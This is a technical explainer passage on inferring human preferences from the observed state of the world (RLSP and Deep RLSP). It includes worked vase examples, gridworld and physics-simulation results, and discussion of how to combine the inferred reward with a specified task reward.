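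$$\pi_t(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_t(s,a;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_t(s,a';\theta)\big)}$$

This is the Boltzmann model again. $\theta$ is the list of weights in Alice's reward function, and $Q_t(s,a;\theta)$ is her expected total reward from step $t$ onwards if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps choosing in the same imperfect way.

If the robot had watched Alice the whole time, it could multiply the probabilities of everything she did, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But it sees only the last state, so it has to add up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

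$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The product is the probability of one complete history. It multiplies the probability that Alice started in $s_{-T}$, the probability of each action she took, and the probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ of each action's result. The sum is the likelihood of the observed state, which is the probability that the robot would find the room like this if Alice's weights were $\theta$. RLSP searches for the weights that maximize this likelihood, after accounting for a prior.

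Designers sometimes specify a task by giving a robot a goal state to reach. The state $s_0$, by contrast, contains information about Alice's preferences only because she has been acting on them. Nobody chose it to communicate a task to the robot.

### A vase that survives five passes

The numbers in this example do not come from the paper. Suppose Alice has walked past the vase five times. Each time, she could have taken another route that was just as good, except that it would have broken the vase. The robot initially considers it equally likely that she is indifferent to the vase or that breaking it would lose her 4 points.

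If she is indifferent, she picks the safe route half the time, and the vase survives all five passes with probability $0.5^5$, or 0.03. If she would lose 4 points by breaking it, she picks the safe route with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 0.98, and the vase survives with probability $0.98^5$, or about 0.91. After finding the vase intact, the robot should assign a probability of $0.91/(0.91+0.03)$, or 0.97, to her caring about it.

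| Times Alice passed the vase | Survival if she is indifferent | Survival if breaking it costs her 4 | Probability that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

An intact vase is evidence about Alice's preferences only if she had opportunities to break it. If she never went near it, it would be intact under both hypotheses, so the robot learns nothing by looking at it. A third hypothesis is that breaking the vase would gain her 4 points. This is very unlikely if the vase is still intact after she has passed it five times, because its chance of surviving would have been about two in a billion.

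The five passes allow 32 different sequences of routes, and only one of them leaves the vase whole. If the robot had found the vase broken, it would have had to add up the probabilities of the other 31, which total 0.97 if Alice is indifferent and 0.09 if she cares. The probability that she cares would then fall from 0.50 to 0.08. The robot would have trouble telling a careful person who had one accident from someone who didn't mind breaking the vase.

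This calculation treats each pass as a separate choice with a fixed loss of reward. In RLSP, the number of broken vases is a feature of every state, so breaking a vase early also lowers Alice's reward at every later step.

### Simulating the past

With infinitely many possible weights, the robot can't compare hypotheses one at a time as in the example. RLSP instead starts with some weights and improves them step by step, using the gradient of the log-likelihood, which gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise it fastest:

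$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\; \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Each $\tau$ is a history that ends in $s_0$. The first factor is the probability of that history, given the state the robot sees and its current guess at Alice's weights. The second factor is the adjustment that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would make if Alice had demonstrated that history. The robot therefore averages these adjustments over the possible histories, giving likelier ones more influence.

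When actions have predictable results, the adjustment for a single history is a simple difference:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = f(\tau) - \mathcal{F}(s_{-T})$$

Here $f(\tau)$ is the list of feature totals along the history, and $\mathcal{F}(s_{-T})$ is the list of totals that a person with weights $\theta$ would collect on average from the same starting state. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the blog post, describes the procedure as a comparison between two simulations. The robot simulates backwards from $s_0$ to find out what Alice must have done. It then simulates forwards from where those pasts began to see what she would do if its current guess about her weights were right. The forward simulation doesn't have to end in $s_0$. The robot raises the weights of features more common in the backward simulation,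 lowers the weights of those more common in the forward one, and stops when the two simulations agree.

In the example with five passes, suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0 on breaking the vase. In the backward simulation, Alice never takes the route that breaks it. In the forward simulation, she is indifferent and would take that route 2.5 times out of five on average, if a whole vase were in place each time. The difference is −2.5, so the robot lowers the weight. When the weight reaches −4, she takes that route only 0.09 times on average in the forward simulation, so any further correction is small.

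However, the difference never quite reaches zero. A larger penalty always makes the intact vase slightly more probable, so the likelihood alone would push the weight down forever, and the prior has to stop it. Shah and colleagues used a Gaussian prior, which pulls every weight towards zero. In the example, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 would give a final weight of about −1.2, and a standard deviation of 2 would give about −2.1. The vase's survival is evidence that Alice cares about it, but the robot's estimate of how much she cares depends partly on the prior's standard deviation, which the programmer chooses, like the weight on an impact penalty.

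There are far too many histories to simulate individually. If Alice can choose from five actions at each step, 20 steps allow about 95 trillion sequences. Shah and colleagues instead used dynamic programming, which reuses partial results. The robot first works backwards from the last step to find Alice's policy at each time. It then moves forwards through the $T$ steps and, for each state, stores only the probability that Alice is there and the combined adjustments of all the histories that lead there. In a world with 500 states, this means considering about 50,000 combinations of step, state and action. The robot still has to list every state, which restricts the exact method to small worlds.

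If actions have uncertain results, the gradient needs another term, because Alice didn't know which result would occur when she chose an action. Without it, the robot would treat a lucky outcome as something she had aimed at. For example, if she bumped into the table and the vase wobbled but didn't fall, she deserves less credit for its survival than if she had walked around the table. Existing formulas approximated this term by assuming many demonstrations, but RLSP has only one state to learn from, so Shah and colleagues derived the exact term.

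RLSP produces a single best estimate of Alice's weights, whereas IRD produces a probability distribution. Shah and colleagues wrote a version of RLSP that samples from the full distribution, but it was slower and noisier in early trials, and they did not pursue it. They suggested that the robot could use the distribution for risk-averse planning or to choose which features to ask Alice about. The single estimate supports neither use, because a weight near zero could mean either that Alice is indifferent or that the robot has no evidence.

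### Why the robot must know how the world works

The likelihood includes the probabilities of each action's possible results, so the robot can't simulate anything without a model of the world's dynamics. The inference about the vase depends on knowing that vases break when people step on them and that broken vases don't mend. If vases repaired themselves overnight, Alice could have stepped on one every day, and finding it whole in the morning would be no evidence that she cared.

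A wrong model can also lead the robot to infer preferences that nobody has. Suppose the robot believes that dust appears only where a person puts it. It will conclude that Alice made an effort to get her vase dusty and wants it to stay that way. The same reasoning gives the right answer for a basket of apples under a tree, because someone did have to put the apples in the basket.

Unlike Alice's preferences, the way vases break is an ordinary fact that a robot can learn without consulting her. Needing a model of the dynamics is therefore less demanding in principle than it sounds, although a robot can't learn the dynamics from a single state. Relative reachability, the penalty on making states harder to reach, needs such a model too, but unlike RLSP, it doesn't require designers to write features by hand.

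### Five gridworlds

Shah and colleagues built five small grid environments to show what RLSP can and can't do. Each one has a true reward, a specified reward that usually leaves something out, the state Alice started from, and the state she left it in. The robot infers a reward from the state it finds, adds it to the specified reward in some proportion, and maximizes the total.

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three alternatives. One robot maximized only the specified reward. Another was also penalized for any difference between the current features and those present when it arrived. The third used the relative reachability penalty instead, with doing nothing as the baseline. Shah and colleagues tuned the balance between the two parts of the reward for every method that had two, including those with penalties. In the results below, the robot using RLSP was given Alice's starting point.

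| Environment | What it tests | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Avoiding a side effect | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Ignoring changes the robot didn't cause | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Inferring an unstated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Allowing a side effect Alice wants | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty weight | Only with a small penalty weight | Succeeds |
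| Batteries, hard | The same, with the train missing from the reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Avoiding a side effect Alice had no occasion to cause | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with the vase, all three methods that go beyond the specified reward keep the robot off the vase, so this test doesn't distinguish inference from penalties. RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, as intended. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, because most of Alice's plausible routes to her door crossed one. This false preference did no harm here, but it shows that inference from a single state can easily mistake things that were merely on Alice's way for things she likes.

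In the second environment, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The specified reward is only for reaching the purple door, but Alice also wants the train and the vases intact. The robot with the deviation penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place and the penalty applied to every change in the train's position. Relative reachability avoided this by comparing the world with one in which the robot did nothing and the train kept moving. RLSP had features for every position on the track but gave them no weight, since a preference for any particular position wouldn't have helped to explain the state the robot observed.

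The apple environment has three apple trees and a basket, and the specified reward is zero everywhere. The basket was empty when Alice started and now contains two apples. RLSP gave a positive weight to apples in the basket, a negative weight to apples on trees and a small positive weight to carrying an apple, and the robot continued harvesting. With either penalty, the robot left the apples where they were. This is an impressive result for a method that sees one state, but we learn little from it about side effects. A penalty can only subtract from a reward, so neither penalty could have made the robot harvest when there was no reward for harvesting.

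The battery environment is the one in which a large penalty weight kept the robot from fetching a battery. Its train is unbreakable but stops if it runs for ten steps without a fresh battery. There were two batteries when Alice started, and there is one when the robot arrives. RLSP solved both the easy version, where the specified reward includes the running train, and the hard version, where it covers only the purple door. RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the moving train that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot delivered the last battery before returning to the door.

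RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries. Running the train uses up batteries in this environment, so wanting the train to run is almost indistinguishable from wanting to get rid of batteries. The mistake was harmless because the robot could only get rid of a battery by putting it in the train. In a room with a bin, the same weights could lead a robot to throw the batteries away.

Lindner and colleagues later tested how much the simulated past contributes to these results. They ran the five environments again with an approximate version of the algorithm, which samples likely pasts instead of adding up all of them, and it behaved just as RLSP had. They also tried a rule that ignores history and rewards the robot for keeping the features close to the observed ones. With the batteries, this rule made the robot protect the last battery instead of using it. With the apples, it worked less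 well than RLSP because it also rewarded the robot for staying where it had started, which kept it away from the farthest tree. The robot also broke the vase under this rule, because the feature counts *broken* vases and the observed room has none, so the rule gave the feature no weight. They expected that counting intact vases instead would have solved this.

The gridworlds favour RLSP because they satisfy its assumptions. In each of them, a single Alice has been acting for a known number of steps to pursue a fixed reward that depends on the features the robot was given. A first demonstration requires this, and the earlier test environments for penalties couldn't have been used because nobody had been arranging the conveyor belts in them to suit their preferences before the agent arrived. The results show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions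 hold in a real house.

### The far-away vase

RLSP failed in one environment, where both penalties succeeded. The vase is far from Alice's route from the bottom left corner to her door, but on the robot's shortest route to the purple door. Alice could have broken it only by taking a long detour, which a Boltzmann-rational person would very rarely take, so an intact vase is about equally likely whatever she thinks of vases. RLSP therefore gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked over the vase.

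The robot's conclusion was reasonable given what it knew. It had no evidence about the vase, as in the row of the illustration where Alice never passes it. But RLSP turned this lack of evidence into a weight of zero, which had the same effect as Alice's original failure to mention the vase. IRD with risk-averse planning would have kept the uncertainty and avoided the vase, given a suitable reference point.

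Shah and colleagues then repeated the experiments without telling the robot where Alice had started. The robot considered every possible starting state equally likely, and it spared the vase. Some of the new histories begin with Alice at the purple door, and her shortest path from there to her own door runs over the vase. Because the vase is still whole, she had a chance to break it in those histories but didn't.

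Now suppose that Alice would have passed the vase once from a quarter of the possible starting points and never from the rest. If she is indifferent, the vase survives with probability $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5$, or 0.875. If she would lose 4 points by breaking it, it survives with probability $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.98$, or 0.995. Seeing the vase intact therefore raises the probability that she cares from 0.50 to 0.53. The change is very small, but a small negative weight on broken vases may be enough if the robot loses little by going around the vase.

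Surprisingly, the robot behaved better when it didn't know the starting state. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that a known starting state leaves only a few plausible histories, to which RLSP overfits, whereas an unknown one makes it consider more varied histories. The carpet results fit this explanation well. When the starting state was unknown, the positive weight that RLSP had wrongly given carpets almost disappeared, because many of the new routes it considered didn't cross a carpet.

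It fits the vase less well. Alice never went near the vase, so its survival is not evidence of what she wants. The robot spared the vase only because it considered journeys she never made, and it would have been equally careful with a worthless jar in the same place. Here, uncertainty about the past works rather like a mild impact penalty, because it protects whatever Alice might have destroyed, whether or not she values it. Unlike a penalty, it loses its effect when the state contains better evidence, such as a missing battery beside a running train.

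In the other environments, not knowing the starting state mostly made the inferred preferences weaker. The negative weight on broken vases shrank, since Alice might have started somewhere that never took her past a vase. Apples in the basket became less valuable because one or both might already have been there, in which case Alice hadn't collected them. The negative weight on broken trains grew slightly, perhaps because some of the new starting points were closer to the track. The robot still harvested apples and delivered the battery, and Shah and colleagues concluded that designers needn't be especially careful in choosing a prior over starting states.

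### How long Alice has been there

The robot also needs a value for $T$, the number of steps Alice has been acting. Shah and colleagues varied the $T$ that RLSP assumed, kept the observed state fixed, and measured how much true reward the robot earned. They left the starting state unknown because, when it is known, a wrong $T$ often makes the observed state impossible to reach.

The robot did worse when the assumed $T$ was too short. Someone who has taken only one or two actions could have been pursuing almost any goal, so the robot remains very uncertain about her reward. In the vase illustration, a robot that assumes one pass when there were five assigns probability 0.66 to Alice caring, compared with 0.97 if it had assumed five.

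When $T$ was too long, the robot still recognised things it shouldn't do, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care, but it became worse at inferring tasks. Suppose Alice has picked two apples and the robot thinks she had 50 chances to do so. By its count, she took only 4 per cent of them, which is what the Boltzmann model predicts if leaving an apple on the tree is worth about 3.2 points more to her than picking it. Two apples out of two chances would have suggested that she prefers picking them.

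RLSP had particular trouble with the batteries. If Alice has acted for 100 steps and used only one battery, she must have let the train stand idle for most of that time and put the battery in at the 98th step. Hardly any reward function would lead her to do that, so RLSP could not find a good explanation, and the robot's performance fell.

Shah and colleagues pointed out that a badly chosen $T$ made the robot no worse than one that followed the specified reward alone, and concluded that RLSP does no harm in such cases. But if the specified reward leaves out a vase, a robot that falls back on that reward will break it. Overestimating $T$ looks safer than underestimating it in these experiments, partly because Alice did care about the things that had survived. If she moved in yesterday and the robot assumes she has lived there for a year, it will infer that she spent the year taking care of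 every fragile object the last tenant left behind, and it may be reluctant to throw any of them out. A long assumed $T$ then has much the same effect as a high penalty weight $\lambda$. However, $T$ is a fact about the past, so Alice can correct the robot by telling it when she moved in, whereas she would have no such easy way to find the right $\lambda$.

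## What a single state leaves out, and how to combine it with a task

Alice can correct a wrong $T$ by telling the robot when she moved in, but Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) makes other assumptions that are harder to correct. It assumes that the robot knows how the world works, that Alice's plans ended when the robot arrived, that she alone arranged the room, and that her wishes never changed. Even if these assumptions hold, the inferred reward favours leaving the room as it is, but Alice has asked the robot to do a task there.

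### Misreading the past

A robot with an incorrect model of the dynamics can infer that Alice wanted the dust on a vase. Without any such model, a robot could still look for regularities and preserve them. For example, if every vase in the house is intact, it would keep them intact. But most cliffs have no warning sign, so the same rule might lead it to stop people from putting signs up.

Knowing the dynamics doesn't help with unfinished plans. Suppose the robot arrives the day before Alice moves out and finds ten packed boxes in the living room, one for each of the last ten evenings. Packing a box takes effort worth 1 point. If she places no value on the boxes, the Boltzmann model gives her a 27 per cent chance of packing one on any given evening, and about a two-in-a-million chance of packing one on all ten. If she values each box in the living room at 4 points, the chance of ten boxes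 is about 62 per cent. The robot becomes almost certain that she likes having boxes there, and it may try to stop the movers from taking them.

The move explains the boxes just as well, but RLSP excludes that explanation because it assumes Alice collects no reward after the robot arrives. Under that assumption, anything she did must have been rewarded by then. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that people make long, multi-stage plans, and that a robot that sees only part of a plan may infer bad rewards. They didn't know how serious the problem would be outside their gridworlds.

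*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) solves part of this problem by dropping both the fixed $T$ and the assumption that the robot sees the end of the person's trajectory. It treats the observed state as a snapshot that could have come from any moment between a person's starting point and her goal. Suppose Alice is in a hall cell that lies on both a 4-cell path to the kitchen and a 10-cell path to the garden. A snapshot taken at a random moment would show her in that cell a quarter of the time on the short path and a tenth of the time on the long one. If the paths are otherwise equally likely, the snapshot makes the kitchen 2.5 times as likely as the garden to be her goal.

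Their algorithm finds such paths by starting at the snapshot and working outwards, forwards to each possible goal and backwards to possible origins. Computer graphics programs similarly trace light from the camera back to the lamp, because most light from the lamp never reaches the camera. An earlier method simulated whole journeys and discarded those that missed the observed state. It took over 300,000 simulated journeys per goal in a grid of 49 cells, while Chandra and colleagues got comparable results with ten.

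One of their tests closely resembles the moving boxes. Someone is spelling a word with lettered blocks when a fire alarm forces her to leave, and the algorithm has to infer the word and which blocks she touched. Its answers correlated strongly with those of 200 human participants on this and the other tasks. However, the algorithm compares a list of possible goals, so it could infer the reason for Alice's boxes only if moving house were on the list. It also infers a person's goal, which is different from what she would mind losing in pursuing it.

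### Wishes that no one acted on

People want the air to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there. Shah and colleagues used this example to show that a state can suit people without being the result of their efforts. The atmosphere remains breathable in spite of what people do, so RLSP would not infer that they care about it. The method could even wrongly infer that people prefer more carbon dioxide, because they have raised its level over many years. Shah and colleagues considered the problem minor for household robots but possibly important for more capable systems.

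Quasars are different because nobody can affect them. They would look the same whatever people wanted, so their state is no evidence of preferences and RLSP leaves their weight at zero. This does no harm as long as the robot can't affect them either. But suppose Alice's vase stands on a shelf that the robot can reach and she can't. The vase has survived for years without any effort from her, so the robot has no more reason to protect it than it had to protect the far-away vase. The more a robot can do that people can't, the more things it can affect for which people's past behaviour gives no evidence of what they want.

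An impact penalty handles these cases better because it doesn't depend on anyone having protected the oxygen or the vase before. It would discourage the robot from using up the oxygen or knocking the vase off the shelf if its measure of change covers those effects.

Some wishes leave no trace in the state of the world because acting on them was too much work. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Bob's room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. The robot can't tell from the mess how clean he would like the room to be. At most, the mess shows that a clean room wasn't worth an hour of Bob's time, and he may lose nothing if the robot spends an hour cleaning it.

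RLSP also assumes a single person. If Alice likes the room at 22 degrees and Bob at 18, they may settle on 20, and RLSP would infer a single resident who prefers 20, though neither of them does. Lindner and colleagues noted that people constrain one another's behaviour, and expected such settings to need new algorithms.

The model also assumes that Alice's preferences don't change. If she quit smoking yesterday after ten years, her ashtrays are still in place, and the model treats them as evidence that she still wants them there. Assuming a longer $T$ makes this worse because it adds more evidence of what she used to want.

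### Two rewards that disagree

Even if the robot inferred Alice's preferences correctly, it would probably do nothing if it simply maximized the inferred reward. RLSP looks for a reward under which Alice would have produced the state the robot found, so that state is likely to score very well. Shah called this "status quo bias" in his dissertation. But Alice's instruction to go to the purple door requires a change.

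Shah and colleagues added the two rewards together:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

$\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ contains the weights RLSP inferred, $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ contains the weights Alice wrote for the task, and $\lambda$ determines how much the task counts. Suppose the task reward is 10 points if the robot walks over the vase, 8 if it takes the detour and 0 if it stays put. Under the inferred reward, the same three plans are worth −3, 0 and +1.

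| Plan | Total | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the vase | −3 + 10λ | −2 | 7 | **17** |
| Detour | 8λ | 0.8 | **8** | 16 |
| Stay put | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |

The detour beats staying put when $8\lambda$ exceeds 1, and walking over the vase beats the detour when $2\lambda$ exceeds 3. The robot therefore stays put when $\lambda$ is below 0.125, takes the detour when $\lambda$ is between 0.125 and 1.5, and breaks the vase when $\lambda$ is above 1.5.

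Designers have the same difficulty setting the weight on an impact penalty. In both cases, one extreme of $\lambda$ makes the robot do nothing and the other makes it ignore the vase. The scale is reversed, however, because $\lambda$ multiplies the penalty in that method, so a high value makes the robot cautious, whereas here it multiplies the task reward, so a high value makes the robot reckless. Dividing the total by $\lambda$ gives the task reward plus $1/\lambda$ times the inferred reward, which has the same form as a task reward with a weighted penalty.

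But a good value of $\lambda$ often exists, which is not always true of the weight on a penalty. In the room with the vase and the dead flowers, no weight on relative reachability led the robot to spare the vase and throw out the flowers. Suppose RLSP has inferred the same −3 for breaking the vase and +1 for staying put, and nothing about the flowers. With the task rewards from that example, the robot does what Alice wants for any $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 1.5. If the dead flowers have been standing there for a week, and the robot takes this as weak evidence that she wants them, worth half a point, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 1.5.

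The designer still has to find a value in that range. Lindner and colleagues wrote that there is "no clear way" to set $\lambda$, because it depends on the scales of the two rewards. In the illustration, doubling all the inferred values would move the limits to 0.25 and 3. For their gridworld tests, they put the weight on the inferred reward and raised it from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because Shah and colleagues had designed the specified rewards to cause bad behaviour, so they knew that a weight of zero was wrong. In a real house, the robot might first change by starting to walk on the carpet, because RLSP had mistakenly inferred that Alice liked the carpet.

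### A Bayesian version of the same compromise

There is a combination that looks more principled. RLSP already has a prior over Alice's weights, normally a Gaussian centred on zero. Shah and colleagues also tried centring it on the reward Alice specified, so that the robot starts from her instructions and revises them in light of the room:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \arg\max_{\theta}\Big[\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{spec}}\rVert^2\Big]$$

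The first term rewards weights that explain the observed state $s_0$. The second penalizes weights for differing from the ones Alice wrote, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ determines how strongly. This formula contains no $\lambda$. If the room is uninformative about a feature, that feature keeps its specified weight.

Shah and colleagues denied that this removes the conflict. Centring the prior on the specified reward means assuming, before the robot has seen the room, that Alice's own reward is probably close to the one she wrote for it. They considered this assumption false. People usually give a robot a task because they want it to change something in a state they have already arranged, so the reward behind the arrangement will differ from the task in a predictable way. For instance, Alice has been going to her own door but has sent the robot to the purple one. The prior still has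 to favour the specified reward, because otherwise the final reward wouldn't lead the robot to do the task. The compromise that $\lambda$ made explicit is now implicit in the choice of $\sigma$.

They compared the two methods in the vase, toy train and battery environments. To make the comparison fair, they fixed $\lambda$ at 1 in the additive method and varied the standard deviation of its prior. A wider prior lets the inferred weights grow larger, which has the same effect as a smaller $\lambda$. Ordinary planning made the robot switch abruptly between plans and often hid any difference between the methods, so they also tested robots that choose their actions with some randomness.

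Overall, the two methods performed very similarly, though the additive one was perhaps slightly more robust. It is also more flexible, because the two rewards don't need to use the same features. For example, Alice could specify the task as a location on a map, while RLSP uses counts of vases and trains.

### Separating Alice's errand from her house rules

The +1 for staying put in the illustration doesn't belong in the robot's reward at all. It comes from Alice's own errand, which took her to a different door, whereas the −3 for the vase is a condition she would want anyone in the room to respect. Shah and colleagues suggested splitting the inferred reward into a task part and a "frame" part, named after the frame problem, and giving the robot only the latter:

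$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{frame}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

The three plans are now worth $-3 + 10\lambda$, $8\lambda$ and 0. The detour beats staying put for any positive $\lambda$, so only the upper limit of 1.5 remains. A designer could choose a very small $\lambda$ and be confident that the robot would neither freeze nor break the vase. This works because the task and the house rules don't conflict in this room. If Alice asked the robot to clear out the vases, and breaking them was the only way to do it, she would again need a $\lambda$ large enough to override the rule against breaking them.

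The split would also address a worry raised by the apple environment. Shah and colleagues praised RLSP for inferring that the robot should harvest apples, but doubted whether this is desirable in general, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

A single errand doesn't reveal which of Alice's preferences are specific to that errand and which apply to others too. For future work, Shah and colleagues proposed modelling Alice as someone who pursues several subgoals in turn, or modelling the room as the work of several people with different goals. If Alice walks to her door, Bob to the kitchen and Carol to the window, and all three go around the vase, then sparing the vase is probably a shared condition. Having several people in the house breaks one of RLSP's assumptions, but under this approach it would provide useful evidence. They also considered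 having the robot tell Alice where the rewards conflict, instead of combining them, so that she can decide.

In his dissertation, Shah placed the method in a similar setting, in which the robot has to maximize a reward that only Alice knows. The robot forms its initial beliefs from what it infers from the room, then updates them as it interacts with her. The incomplete evidence from a single state then matters less, but Alice once again has to spend time answering questions.

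### Starting from inverse reward design

Inverse reward design (IRD) could supply the initial beliefs instead. The robot would use IRD to interpret the reward Alice wrote for the training environment, then use the resulting posterior as the prior for RLSP in her house.

Suppose the training environment contained no vases. IRD then leaves the value of breaking one as uncertain as before, say equally likely to be −4, 0 or +4. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected value would walk over the vase rather than lose 2 points by taking a detour. Now suppose the robot finds the vase intact in a room where Alice has had five equally easy chances to break it. As in the earlier illustration, the probability that the vase is still intact is 0.91 if the value of breaking it is −4, 0.03 if it is 0, and almost zero if it is +4. The average falls to about −3.9, and the same robot takes the detour.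 It needs neither a worst-case rule nor a reference point, because the state of the room provides the information missing from Alice's reward.

If she never went near the vase, all three values remain equally likely, and the robot still needs a cautious planning rule. But unlike the robot that walked over the far-away vase, it represents its uncertainty, which would require the slower version of RLSP that samples from the full distribution.

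The combination is awkward to test because IRD needs a training environment separate from the world where the robot later acts, and RLSP needs a world that somebody has been arranging. Lavaland has no residents, and Alice's gridworlds have no proxy reward written for a separate training environment. IRD estimates what Alice wants the robot to do, while RLSP estimates what she was doing for herself. Updating one estimate on the other treats them as a single reward, so the objection to the Bayesian method also applies here, at least in part.

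### Deep RLSP

The exact algorithm requires known dynamics, hand-written features, and a world small enough to list every state. Lindner and colleagues tried to remove these restrictions with Deep RLSP, a version that uses neural networks.

The robot first collects data by acting at random. A network learns to encode each state as 30 numbers from which another network can reconstruct it, and these numbers become the features. Lindner and colleagues learned the features separately from the reward because a single network learning both from one observed state could have assigned a reward of 1 to that state and 0 to all others. Such a reward would be useless even though it explains the observation perfectly.

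Two more networks simulate the past. One estimates which action a person probably took to arrive in the current state, and the other estimates which state she was in before that action. The robot can simulate any number of steps backwards by alternating between them. It then compares these simulated pasts with forward simulations, as RLSP does.

However, the dynamics are only partly learned, because the forward simulations still use a perfect simulator. When Lindner and colleagues replaced it with a learned model, the rewards and behaviour didn't transfer to the real environment. They also dropped the correction for lucky outcomes that Shah and colleagues derived for RLSP. The omission probably matters little in their physics simulator, where the results of actions are almost entirely predictable, but it could matter in a house.

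Most of their tests used simulated bodies: a pole balanced on a cart, a two-legged "cheetah" that runs, and a one-legged hopper. They trained a policy on the true reward, took between 1 and 50 states from its behaviour, and gave Deep RLSP only those states. The table shows the average true reward over three runs. "Matching features" is the history-free rule from the gridworld tests, which rewards the robot when its state resembles the observed ones. GAIL is a standard imitation method that is also given the actions taken in those states.

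| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 10 states | Matching features, 10 states | GAIL, 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, episode ends if it falls | 3,274 | 68 | 47 | 159 | 813 |
| Hopper, penalty if it falls | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

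From a single state, Deep RLSP got the cheetah to run forwards and earn about a third of the reward it could have earned. This is impressive, though the task is easier than it sounds because each state includes the speed of every joint as well as its position. The two rows for the hopper differ so much because the learned policy hops but tends to fall forward. If a fall ends the episode, a robot that stands still scores better.

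The average makes the pole results look more reliable than they are. The standard error for one state is 299, almost as large as the score itself, which suggests that one run went well and two failed.

The simple matching rule did better than Deep RLSP at running backwards and about as well at several other tasks. Apparently, one snapshot of a running body describes running well enough that the robot doesn't need to reconstruct how the body got there. These tasks therefore show that a robot can learn behaviour from a state, but they're weak evidence that simulating the past helps. Simulating the past is how the robot can distinguish a vase Alice protected from dust she ignored.

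Better evidence comes from two skills that an automatic search had produced and for which nobody had a reward function. From one state, the cheetah learned to balance on its front leg and hop slowly forwards, although it sometimes fell over. It needed 50 states to reproduce a jump well. The matching rule failed at both. Lindner and colleagues judged these results by watching videos, because the numerical measure of similarity they tried was inconclusive. With further training on the learned rewards, the jumping became erratic, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall or do forward flips. The inferred rewards were good enough for limited optimization, but further optimization exploited their errors.

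Deep RLSP could look back no more than ten steps. When it looked back up to 30, errors in the learned models accumulated and the results got worse. In Alice's house, the evidence for sparing the vase is that she has walked around it for months, so a ten-step past would rarely include a time when she could have broken it.

Collecting the data at random is also a problem. A pole falls over almost immediately under random control, so the training data didn't include a balanced pole until Lindner and colleagues added examples from an expert. A household robot that learned by acting at random would likewise collect little data on intact vases, and someone would have to replace the ones it broke.

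### No vases in the new tests

None of the physics tasks involved a side effect. Deep RLSP, the approximate algorithm, matched RLSP in the five gridworlds, some of which test side effects, but Lindner and colleagues had turned off feature learning there and used the hand-written features. The two doors in those rooms are just locations, and nothing about them would lead a network to treat them as important. It remained unclear whether learned features would include anything like "broken vases". In a blog post about the work, Lindner and colleagues called the method promising for learning constraints such as not breaking the vase, but left that for later.

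They also pointed out that the "human" and the "robot" in their physics tests were the same agent, so once Deep RLSP had inferred the cheetah's behavior, it could just reproduce it. A robot in Alice's room has a different body and a different task from hers, so it would face the full problem of combining the inferred reward with the reward for its own task.

### Inferring preferences from scenes since 2021

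Since then, much of the work on reading preferences from a scene has come from research on tidying robots, which is about where objects belong rather than what a robot must not disturb. *TIDEE* (2022) describes a system that explores a simulated home, detects objects that are out of place, such as a remote control on the floor, and puts them somewhere more usual. It relies on common knowledge about homes, not on what one resident wants. In *Knolling Bot* (2023), Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on layouts of tidied tables so that a robot arm could arrange new objects similarly.

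The closest test of individual preferences is the PARSEC benchmark. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people each arrange six sets of household objects in a virtual pantry, fridge or similar space. They then removed some objects from an arrangement and tested how well several systems could put them back where that person had put them. A system given only the current, partly filled scene got 37 per cent of the placements right, and 31 per cent in kinds of spaces it hadn't trained on. Their own system, which uses a language model and is also given the same person's earlier arrangements, got 59 per cent.

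The gap doesn't isolate the value of the extra arrangements, because the weaker system had no language model. Another language-model system, which used one earlier arrangement but not the current scene, got 44 per cent. Exact matching is also a strict standard. When 108 people rated the results, they accepted most variations in where things went, but objected to irrelevant objects in easily accessible or special-purpose places, such as a vegetable drawer. Ramachandruni and Chernova used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so current models might do considerably better.

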